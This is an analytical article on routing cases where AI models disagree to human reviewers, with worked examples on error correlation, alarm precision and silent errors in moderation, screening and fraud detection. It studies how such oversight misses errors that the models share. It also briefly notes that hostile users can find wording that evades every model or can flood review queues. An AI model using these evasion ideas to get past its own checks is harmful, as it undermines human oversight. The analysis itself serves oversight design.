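# The operational economics of sending AI disagreements to human reviewers

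## How disagreement sends a case to a person

Many organisations let software make routine decisions about posts, payments and medical scans, and keep a limited staff for the cases that software handles badly. Picking out those cases is hard because nobody knows the right answer when the decision is made. One method is to compare two or more judgments of the same item. The system acts on the shared answer if the judgments match, and sends the case to a person to decide if they differ.

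In content moderation, several language models, or several runs of one model, label each post as acceptable or not, and a moderator reviews the posts they disagree on. In medical imaging, two readers examine the same scan separately, and a further reading settles any disagreement. One of the two readers is now sometimes a computer program. In fraud detection, a statistical classifier and a second model assess the same payment, and an analyst reviews the payments they disagree on.

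### From arrival to decision

A case is one item that needs a decision, such as a post, a payment or a mammogram. Two or more judges, at least one of them a model, assess each case separately. If they agree, the system acts automatically, for example by leaving a post up or taking it down. If they disagree, the case is called an alarm and goes to a person. The person's decision settles the case and may later be used to train the models.

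In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a small system of this kind for offensive comments in Korean. A language model first searched the web and wrote a note on the cultural background of each comment. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then each labelled the comment offensive or not. If all three gave the same label, that label stood and no person saw the comment. If the labels differed, the comment went to three graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany, who read the same note and voted.

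Of 171 comments, 28 raised an alarm and went to human reviewers. The reported 83.6% cut in human workload counts comments rather than readings. Three students read each of the 28, so the system used 84 human readings, about half of what a single moderator would have needed to read all 171 comments. The students got 21 of the 28 right. The three copies agreed on the other 143 comments, and 31 of those decisions were wrong. These are silent errors, cases that raise no alarm because all the models agree on the wrong answer. They made up most of the system's 38 mistakes, and better reviewers could not have corrected them because no reviewer saw them. The comments were chosen because they depend on cultural knowledge, so an ordinary stream would presumably contain more easy cases and a smaller share of errors.

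Two judges can disagree in only one way, but with more judges the designer has to decide how many dissenting votes count as disagreement. *LLM-C3MOD* flags a case when one of three judges dissents. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which uses committees of language models to check database queries, likewise accepts a query only when every judge agrees. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, treat four votes out of five as agreement.

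Some systems save money by getting a second judgment only on certain cases. *SIRF* (2026) describes a production risk-control system in which a fast model based on decision trees flags a case and a larger model rejudges it. The larger model escalates cases it scores as almost certainly bad, releases those it scores as almost certainly good, and leaves the rest under the existing controls. In the fraud pipeline described in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), only payments with a middling score from the classifier go on to a language model, which gathers evidence and gives its own verdict. The drawback of both designs is that a bad case that the first model scores as clearly good never gets a second judgment.

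The last step is to feed human decisions back to the models. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the standard arrangement in moderation, where people label content under written guidelines and developers train models on those labels. Developers can also train on reviewers' decisions about alarms, but these cases are not representative of the traffic. An organisation that checks only its alarms learns the right answer only for those cases, a problem known as selective labels. If Park and colleagues had retrained their models on the students' decisions alone, the training data would have included none of the 31 silent errors.

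### Where the second judgment comes from

The most obvious source of disagreement is a separate model with its own training data or design. Most models output a score, and the operator chooses an operating point, the score above which the model flags a case. Two models can therefore disagree because they rank cases differently or merely because their operators set different operating points. How much they disagree also depends on what each one scores. Malik (2026), in *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?*, trained one model to score Bitcoin transactions and another to score the addresses behind them, then used each to select the riskiest 1% of addresses for a money-laundering review. Of all the addresses that either model selected, both selected only 8.7% in the pooled test data and an average of 37% in period-by-period comparisons.

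Some systems measure disagreement without acting on it. *InterFuse* (2026) scores each payment with up to five models and computes how far their scores diverge, but it fills its review queue with the top 1% of payments by combined risk. A poor second model can also raise alarms by disagreeing with the first. On a balanced sample of payments, Sharma's investigating language model was right 65.0% of the time, while the classifier alone was right 71.7% of the time. The classifier was right in most of the cases where the two differed, so an analyst reviewing those cases would mostly be correcting the language model.

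Asking one model the same question several times is a cheaper way to produce disagreement. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can differ between runs. *LLM-C3MOD* relies on this by using three copies of GPT-4o, and it also tested a mixed panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5. The mixed panel agreed on 78% of comments, compared with 84% for the three copies, so it would send about a third more comments to a person. Its unanimous answers were also right slightly less often (72% against 75%). That gap is too small on 171 comments to rank the two designs, but it suggests that mixing models does not guarantee more accurate automatic decisions.

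A single model can also play several roles. Wawer and Chudziak gave one model five different instructions, each asking it to judge comments with a focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The five roles failed to reach a four-to-one majority on 762 of 1,000 comments. The sample was not meant to represent ordinary traffic, but a system that sent three quarters of its cases to people would hardly be worth building. Wawer and Chudziak propose a narrower trigger based on the written justifications as well as the verdicts. It selects the 127 comments where the roles gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions. This trigger lost its advantage when the five instructions were identical and only the random seed changed.

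In breast screening, the disagreement is between a model and a human reader. In the British programme, two people read each mammogram and separately decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they differ, the case goes to arbitration, a further human reading that settles it. Some centres also arbitrate every case that both readers would recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 50,000 women, replaced the second reader with a Google system, and had pairs of readers arbitrate. A person still reads every mammogram before any disagreement can arise, so the AI can save only the second reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* points out that the total number of human readings depends heavily on how often the AI and the people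 disagree.

### The alternative: one model's own confidence

Deferral means handing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's answer. Disagreement is one trigger for it. The older trigger is a single model's low confidence in its answer, which *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970. This trigger needs no second judgment and can work well. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) treated long written reasoning as a sign of uncertainty because it tends to go with wrong answers. On 500 very hard mathematics problems, handing the 7.5% with the longest reasoning to a person cut the error rate of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the remaining problems from 3% to about 1%. The same rule did not reduce the error rate of OpenAI's o3.

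This trigger's weakness is the confident error, a wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability, because no threshold on the model's own confidence can catch it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) finds that language models are poorly calibrated about their own mistakes, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests whether extra indicators can predict when a moderating model is wrong. A second model provides a different kind of evidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) has one model answer a question and a second model read the answer, then measures how improbable each word is under the second model. The paper scores each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, the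 second model's signal scored 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But on trivia questions with a supporting text, when Llama-3-8B answered and Qwen-7B checked, the first model's own uncertainty did better, at 0.885 against 0.772. All the models in these tests were small.

The gain looks even smaller in Wawer and Chudziak's comparison. The AUROC was 0.61 for one model's stated confidence, 0.64 for agreement among ten repeated samples, 0.66 for the votes of the five roles, and 0.72 for the votes and justifications together. They were also predicting which comments human annotators disagree about, and annotators can disagree about a comment without the model being wrong.

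A system can combine the two triggers. Nguyen Hong and colleagues train a small network on the average confidence of three or five image classifiers and a measure of their conflict, so that it learns when the group tends to err. Across twelve medical image datasets, this reduced their summary measure of error across all deferral rates by an average of 68.2%. But the network receives the same inputs when the classifiers confidently agree on a wrong answer as when they confidently agree on the right one.

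### A running example

In this invented example, a platform receives 100,000 cases a day. The base rate, or share of cases that are truly harmful, is 1%, so 1,000 cases are harmful and 99,000 are harmless. Two models judge every case. Each catches 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one model doesn't change the chance that the other makes it too. The platform removes what both models flag, leaves up what neither flags, and sends the rest to reviewers.

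| | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | All cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models flag | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 810 | 0.03 × 0.03 × 99,000 ≈ 89 | 899 | Automatic removal |
| One model flags | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 180 | 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 × 99,000 ≈ 5,762 | 5,942 | Alarm |
| Neither model flags | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.97 × 0.97 × 99,000 ≈ 93,149 | 93,159 | Stays up |

The middle row has a factor of 2 because either model can be the one that flags. The alarm rate, the share of all cases that raise an alarm, is 5.9%. The alarm precision, the share of alarms that involve a truly harmful case, is 180 out of 5,942, or 3.0%, so a reviewer opens about 33 cases for each harmful one. Each day there are also 99 silent errors, of which ten are harmful cases that pass unseen and 89 are harmless cases that the platform removes automatically.

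One of these models on its own would miss 100 harmful posts a day and wrongly remove 2,970 harmless ones. If the reviewers never err, adding the second model and 5,942 reviews reduces this to 10 missed and 89 wrongly removed. Reviewers therefore spend most of their time clearing harmless posts that one model flagged by mistake, and comparatively little catching harmful ones. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on how much harm a wrongful removal does and how much a review costs.

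Assuming that two models err independently gives a favorable estimate of how many errors their disagreements will catch. Error correlation describes how strongly the models tend to be wrong on the same cases, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). At any value above 0, some errors that would have sent a case to a person go unnoticed because both models give the same wrong answer.

### What it costs to run

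An arrangement like this uses computing and reviewer time, adds delay, leaves some errors uncaught, and can be exploited by hostile users. Computing is the easiest of these to quantify. Wawer and Chudziak's panel needs five model answers per case. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, an average answer to a hard mathematics problem cost 0.4 to 8 cents at 2025 prices, depending on the model. Gorbett and Jana's method is cheaper because the second model reads text but doesn't generate any.

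Reviewer time is scarcer. Sharma cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime. Some alarms create avoidable work because models also disagree on cases that people find easy. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) counts these alarms as a loss of efficiency, not safety. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, but employees quoted in Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) describe "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff.

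Delay depends on staffing. If review work keeps arriving faster than reviewers can do it, the backlog grows without limit. Zellinger and Thomson leave out this delay by assuming a human expert who answers instantly and perfectly. The timing of the handover also matters, because calling a reviewer late wastes computation and calling one early wastes the reviewer's time. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* therefore monitors a model's reasoning as it unfolds.

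The errors that remain after review are those that caused no disagreement, and so never reached a reviewer, and those the reviewers made themselves. A person's answer isn't necessarily better than the AI's. In a statement reported by Dupré, Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against violating content.

Hostile users can add to all of these costs. They can look for wording that gets past every model, such as the coded language for drug sales that Meta lists among its emerging problems. They can also use up reviewers' time by submitting many cases on which the models are likely to disagree.

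## Which errors disagreement catches and which it misses

When a decision has only two possible answers, such as leaving a post up or removing it, two models that disagree cannot both be right or both be wrong. Every alarm therefore contains exactly one model error. Every silent error contains two, because both models made the same mistake. Adding up all the errors gives an identity:

error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2 = alarm rate + 2 × silent-error rate

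The identity holds for any two models on any set of cases, whether or not their errors are independent. In the running example, each model makes 100 + 2,970 = 3,070 errors a day, so the pair makes 6,140. The independent models raise 5,942 alarms and make 99 silent errors, and 5,942 + 2 × 99 = 6,140.

If the accuracy of both models stays fixed, two fewer alarms mean one more silent error. Suppose a platform replaces its second model with an equally accurate one and the number of alarms drops. The platform has less to review only because some errors are now in cases that no reviewer sees. Alarms can also drop because the models have become more accurate. To tell which has happened, the platform needs to estimate the error rates, which requires checking some cases that raised no alarm.

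*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) states the same relation in another form and illustrates it with four cases. Two models are each wrong on two of the cases, and on one of these they give the same wrong answer. They agree on two cases in total, so the agreement rate happens to equal each model's accuracy of 50%, even though one of the two answers they agree on is wrong.

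### The running example with shared errors

If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a case with probability e² + ρe(1 − e), and they disagree with probability 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e). Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and each model misses 10% of harmful posts and flags 3% of harmless ones. Both models then miss a harmful post with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, and both flag a harmless one with probability 0.0009 + 0.5 × 0.0291 = 0.01545.

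| Per day | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 5,942 | 2,971 |
| Harmful cases among the alarms | 180 | 90 |
| Alarm precision | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Harmful cases that stay up unseen | 10 | 55 |
| Harmless cases removed automatically | 89 | 1,530 |
| All silent errors | 99 | 1,585 |

Reviewers could not detect the change from their queue. They have half as much work and still find one harmful post in every 33 they open. But silent errors, most of them wrongful removals, have risen sixteenfold. The second model still helps, but only about half as much as predicted under the assumption of independent errors.

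### More than two answers

The identity fails when there are three or more possible answers, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose a platform can leave a post up, restrict it to adults or remove it, and the right decision is to leave it up. If one model chooses to restrict it and the other to remove it, their disagreement involves two errors. The right-hand side therefore needs a third term, the share of cases on which both models are wrong in different ways.

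With that extra term, alarms can fall at fixed accuracy without any rise in silent errors. For example, two cases with one error each might become one case where the models give different wrong answers and one case that both get right. There are still two errors, but they raise one alarm instead of two, and neither is silent.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is, and the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the share of cases with at least one error that disagreement fails to flag. In a two-way decision, the second probability is always 1. In the running example, the product is 1.6% if errors are independent and 35% if their correlation is 0.5.

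### How often real models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options and random choice would give 13%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after the analysis controlled for a common developer and, where known, a common architecture and similar size.

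These percentages describe what happens once both models have failed. They don't measure how often both fail, and they are not error correlations. They matter most for systems that choose among several policies or categories.

In a more recent example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The paper concludes that voting does not help because the models fail together. Weak models also explain part of the gap, since some on the panel were right less than 60% of the time. The vote was still about ten percentage points more accurate than the average model.

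Sending every disagreement to a person would have left at most five errors undetected, because at least one model was right on 300 of the 305 questions. It would also have required a person to review at least 205 questions, or about two thirds of them. Of the five questions that every model got wrong, one depended on a document that the models never received, and another was ambiguous.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on two-way decisions. The study asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their picks with reference answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their average error correlation was 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average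 accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The 0.5 in the running example is therefore not pessimistic for strong models, though neither test used a platform's real traffic.

Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would disagree on 14.7% of cases, which would go to reviewers, and both be wrong on 0.6%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would disagree on 6.5% and both be wrong on 4.8%. More than half of each judge's errors would then never reach a reviewer.

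*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher error correlation, 0.77, for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But Spiro measures error as forecast probability minus outcome. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so part of the correlation comes from the events rather than from flaws the models share.

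### Asking the same model again

Repeated answers from one model share even more of their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They divided each error into a part that the model repeats each time it answers the question and a part that varies between attempts. For the median model, the repeated part made up 91% of the variance in errors. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

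In the same study, groups of five copies also read one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds, the spread of answers within a group had shrunk by 93%, but the repeated part of the error was essentially unchanged. A system that used the spread as its trigger would have lost most of its alarms while still making nearly all of the same errors. The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings, because these were small models with limited room to reason and they were making numerical estimates, not two-way decisions. Even so, models should probably answer separately before anything compares their answers.

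*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how often a model's repeated answers agreed on four-option, graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, its majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, so this is weak evidence about the error rate of a current moderation system. But in a smaller check with ten answers per question, Claude Opus 4.7's majority answer was also wrong 36% of the time at that level of agreement. In both model families, the largest model agreed with itself most often but was not the most accurate.

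### What buys independence

Changing vendor adds less independence than one might expect. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between different Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer added only 6.6 percentage points to agreement on wrong answers on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similar ability seems to predict similar answers better than a shared developer does.

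*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested whether an auditor from another model family would make different errors from a fact-checking system's judge. Using another family did not reduce the errors they shared. A judge from Google's Gemma family and the larger of two judges from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than the two Qwen judges had with each other. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one did produce different errors. However, the study compared only six arrangements, and the difference in decisiveness may be little more than a difference in operating point.

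A much weaker second model does make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, against 89% for the leading ones. With those averages, the identity implies that a leading model and a small one would disagree on about 35% of cases and both be wrong on 4.8%. Two leading models, with an average correlation of 0.44, would disagree on about 11% and both be wrong on 5.5%. Replacing the second leading model with a small one would triple the reviewers' work and remove only about one in eight of the errors that disagreement misses. Low correlation alone is a poor reason to choose a second model.

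Retraining helps a little at most. Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges that differed only in their random seed, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. None of these comparisons varied the training data alone, so the value of separate data is unclear. Separate data could plausibly make errors more independent, particularly if the second model sees information the first lacks, such as a user's account history.

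Different prompts can produce plenty of disagreement without making errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, pairs of judges with the same prompt style had errors no more alike than pairs with different styles. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The spread of answers grew about fourfold, but the error of the group's combined answer changed by about 1% at most.

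When a model chooses from a list, changing the order of the options is a more promising test. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of the questions. Some of its apparent certainty came from where an option appeared in the list. Shuffling exposes that kind of error but misses a wrong answer that the model gives in every order.

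Even a measured correlation can mislead if a few models share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues took the votes of ten judges and reversed the reference answers on up to 20% of response pairs, choosing pairs where judges biased towards one position had backed the response that now counted as wrong. Measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent. But among the pairs on which at least three quarters of the judges agreed, the share of right answers fell to 79%. An average over all pairs of models and all cases can hide a group of models that fail together on one kind of case. An attacker trying to fool every model at once would target such a group.

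### Cases that people dispute and cases that are costly to get wrong

The cases discussed so far had a right answer that at least one model could miss, but in moderation people often disagree about the answer too. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones, and found that moderators disagreed in about one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed actions were in cases involving a bot. Typically, a keyword filter had removed a harmless comment and a person restored it.

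Disputes between a bot and a person were fairly easy to settle from the text. Llama 70B, the best of six language models, scored 0.59 on them, close to its 0.61 on cases that human moderators handled without dispute. It scored 0.51 on disputes among human moderators. (The score is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over approvals and removals.) A disagreement can therefore mean that one judge made a crude mistake, which almost any reviewer will fix, or that the community has no settled answer, in which case another reviewer might well have decided differently.

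Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, asks whether the comments that people dispute are also the ones worth sending to a person. The study used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. A cheap commercial model, which the paper does not name, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment and gave a probability for each answer. Yadav compared two ways to choose comments for review:

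- The model's own uncertainty, which is highest when its probability that the comment is toxic is close to 50%.
- The average uncertainty over six narrower questions, such as whether the comment is a threat, an insult or obscene.

The narrower questions had an AUROC of 0.75 for finding the quarter of comments that divided raters most. The model's own uncertainty scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance. This uncertainty was often low for sarcastic or coded comments that split the raters.

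Yadav then assigned a cost to each decision. Leaving a comment up costs 5 times the share of raters who call it toxic, removing it has a cost equal to the share who do not, and a review costs 0.5. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it costs 0.5, the same as a review, so the review saves nothing. If a sixth do, leaving it up and removing it both cost 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. With these costs, the comments most worth reviewing are those that a minority of raters find toxic, rather than the most disputed ones.

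The ranking of the signals reversed under this measure. Yadav averaged the cost over all possible amounts of review, so lower scores are better. The model's own uncertainty scored 0.504. The narrower questions scored 0.542, barely better than choosing at random, which scored 0.546. Perfect knowledge of the raters' views would have scored 0.417.

The model's own uncertainty worked partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters judged the comment toxic. That is close to one-sixth, the point where even the cheaper automatic action has its highest expected cost. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing comments near 50% did slightly worse than choosing at random. Choosing them by the expected cost of the cheaper automatic action scored 0.505, as good as the original uncertainty signal. An operator with reliable probabilities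 can also recalculate this expected cost whenever the costs change.

The result for human disagreement is also fragile. The advantage of the narrower questions disappeared on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, where their AUROC was 0.52. On a subset of Civil Comments that several models scored, the uncertainty of classifiers built for toxicity worked better than the narrower questions. Yadav's distinction between the two goals seems sounder than recommending any one signal.

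The study did not test disagreement between two separate models. The goal such disagreement serves probably depends on how the operator sets up the models. Two models with operating points at the boundary where errors matter most will mostly disagree about cases near that boundary, while models instructed to favour different values will disagree where those values conflict. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* proposes sending a case to an expert only if the expert could reduce the uncertainty, and giving no answer if the case is inherently ambiguous. It reports benefits when the two kinds of uncertainty do not overlap too much. A platform must decide whether a post stays up, but it could send disputed cases to a policy team and routine mistakes to ordinary reviewers.

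### Using the reasons as well as the votes

Wawer and Chudziak try to separate kinds of disagreement by comparing the justifications that their five roles write. For each comment they calculate q, the share of the roles that voted with the majority, and S, the average similarity of the ten possible pairs of justifications. They use a language model to turn each justification into a list of numbers, and measure the similarity of two justifications by the cosine of the angle between their lists.

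The roles count as agreeing if q is at least 0.80, which means four votes out of five. Their reasons count as similar if S is at least 0.72, a threshold that Wawer and Chudziak chose on 200 separate comments. The two tests define four states. In the 1,000-comment test, human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, came out as follows:

| Reasons | Votes | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
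| Similar (S ≥ 0.72) | Agree (q ≥ 0.80) | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different (S < 0.72) | Agree (q ≥ 0.80) | 197 | 0.34 |
| Different (S < 0.72) | Disagree (q < 0.80) | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar (S ≥ 0.72) | Disagree (q < 0.80) | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak interpret similar reasons with different votes as a sign of conflicting values, meaning that the roles identify the same features in a comment but weigh them differently. People disagreed most about these 127 comments, but the gap between 0.81 and 0.73 is small, and far more comments (635) had both different reasons and different votes. The test counted the most disputed quarter of comments, about 250, as needing review. A trigger that selected only the 127 could catch at most about half of those.

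The top row fits the theory poorly. Comments should be safest to automate when the roles agree for similar reasons, yet people disputed those comments more than ones where the roles agreed for different reasons. With only 41 comments, this could be chance. It could also mean that agreement is better evidence when the roles reach it for different reasons, much as two witnesses are more convincing if they have not copied each other.

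The roles also split suspiciously often, voting three to two on 76.2% of the 1,000 comments, whereas five coin tosses would split that way only 62.5% of the time. The instructions seem to push the roles into opposing camps, with harm and community norms on one side and free expression and the law on the other. That may help find conflicts of values, but it inflates the number of split votes.

### How disagreement compares with confidence

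Wawer and Chudziak also compared their scheme with six other signals. The table shows each signal's correlation with the amount of human disagreement, and its AUROC and F1 for picking out the most disputed quarter of comments.

| Signal | Correlation | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one model | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
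| Split of the votes among five roles | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Variety of meaning among ten answers from one model | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Difference between the justifications alone | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four states, from votes and justifications | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labelled comments | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Sending every comment to a person would score an F1 of about 0.40, so the simpler signals are less useful than their scores make them look. The four states do better than any other method that needs no labelled training examples. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3 replaced GPT-5.4-Nano, the four states still beat the difference between the justifications alone, the only other signal in that test. A small classifier trained on 200 labelled comments does about as well as the four states. An operator that already has a few hundred comments with several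 human ratings each could train one, though this one also needed the five roles' answers as input.

Direct comparisons of how well these signals predict model error, rather than human disagreement, are smaller and less clear. On 50 science questions, Ding found that agreement among repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the three measures. Gorbett and Jana present repeated sampling and a second model's surprise as complementary, and do not claim that the latter is better in general. Repeated sampling measures how much one model's answers vary, while a second model's surprise can flag an answer that the first gives every time.

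Nguyen Hong and colleagues report a large gain from combining confidence with disagreement, but they calculate both scores from the models' averaged prediction. The confidence score is the highest probability in that average, and the disagreement score is its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Three models that all assign 50% to both classes can produce the same average as models that make confident but opposing predictions, so the disagreement score cannot distinguish shared doubt from conflict. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a haemorrhage, the confidence score completely determines the entropy, so the second score adds no information. Any improvement must then come from learning a better rule for using confidence.

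## What sets the number of alarms

When harm is rare, nearly all alarms are harmless cases that one model wrongly flagged, because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. The length of the queue then depends mostly on how often the models flag harmless cases, and its precision depends heavily on the base rate of harm.

Suppose two models make independent errors, and each catches a share c of harmful cases and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the base rate is b, then:

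alarm rate = b × 2c(1 − c) + (1 − b) × 2f(1 − f)

The alarm precision is the first term divided by the whole sum. With c at 0.9 and f at 0.03, as in the running example, changing only the base rate gives:

| Base rate | Alarms per 100,000 cases | Harmful cases among them | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,038 | 1,800 | 25.6% |
| 1% | 5,942 | 180 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 5,832 | 18 | 0.3% |

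If harmful posts become ten times rarer, the queue shrinks by less than 2%, but reviewers open 324 cases instead of 33 to find one harmful post.

Disagreement is also weak evidence of harm. A flag from one model multiplies the odds that a post is harmful by 30, because the model flags 90% of harmful posts and 3% of harmless ones. But in a disagreement the other model has cleared the post, which divides the odds by almost 10, so the two results together multiply them by about 3. If 1% of all posts are harmful, 23% of the posts that a model working alone flags are harmful, compared with 3% of the posts on which two models disagree.

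### Moving the operating points

An operator can shorten the queue by raising the score at which each model flags a post. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width. A model that catches 90% of harmful posts at a false-flag rate of 3% could then be set to catch about 80% at a rate of 1%. With both models at the higher threshold, alarms fall from 5,942 to 2,280 a day and precision rises to 14%. Wrongful automatic removals drop from 89 to 10 a day, but the number of harmful posts that stay up without human review rises from 10 to 40.

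Running two models at different operating points creates alarms even if the models rank every post identically. If one runs at the 3% setting and the other at the 1% setting, they disagree on every post that scores between the two cut-offs, which is about 1,980 harmless posts and 100 harmful ones. The second model adds nothing in this case, because one model with two cut-offs would pick out the same posts.

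### Adding models

The next table uses the original error rates to compare rules for two, three and five models. It assumes that the models err independently and that reviewers never err.

| Rule | Reviews a day | Alarm precision | Harmful posts left up | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, review every split | 5,942 | 3.0% | 10 | 89 |
| Three models, review every split | 8,913 | 3.0% | 1 | 3 |
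| Three models, majority decides | 0 | none | 28 | 262 |
| Five models, review every split | 14,395 | 2.8% | under 1 | under 1 |
| Five models, review only 3–2 splits | 919 | 8.8% | under 1 | under 1 |

Adding a third model raises the number of alarms by half if people review every case that is not unanimous. The queue then contains 90 more harmful posts, but the platform would have removed 81 of these anyway because the first two models had both flagged them. The 2,971 extra reviews therefore catch only nine more harmful posts, or one per 330 reviews or so. They also prevent about 86 wrongful removals, so it takes about 31 extra reviews to prevent one error of either kind.

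Adding the second model achieved much more per review. Compared with one model acting alone, the two models and 5,942 human reviews caught 90 more harmful posts, or one for every 66 reviews, and prevented one error of either kind for every two reviews.

Requiring more than one dissent reduces the number of alarms. With three models, a split always has exactly one dissenter, so a rule that requires two dissents sends nothing to reviewers and lets the majority decide. This makes about three times as many errors as two models backed by reviewers. With five models, if four matching votes count as agreement, as in Wawer and Chudziak's scheme, reviewers see only the 3–2 splits, and the system seems to perform almost perfectly with 919 reviews a day.

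That result depends almost entirely on the models making errors independently. Suppose instead that each pair of models has an error correlation of 0.5, and that the chance of error varies between cases according to a beta distribution, a common way to model shared difficulty. The five-model rule then needs 2,514 reviews, leaves 51 harmful posts up and removes 1,392 harmless ones. Two models with the same correlation need 2,971 reviews, leave 55 harmful posts up and remove 1,530 harmless ones, so the three extra models help very little.

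### Where fraud and money-laundering alerts come from

Most of the evidence on how large review queues behave comes from fraud and money-laundering teams at banks, which have run such queues for many years. These teams call a flagged transaction or customer an alert. Most alerts are not alarms in the sense used so far, because they come from a single rule or score, with no second judgment that could disagree. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, describes the dominant approach as software that checks transactions against presumed patterns of illicit behaviour. A typical rule in the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (2026) raises an alert on any cash deposit above €10,000.

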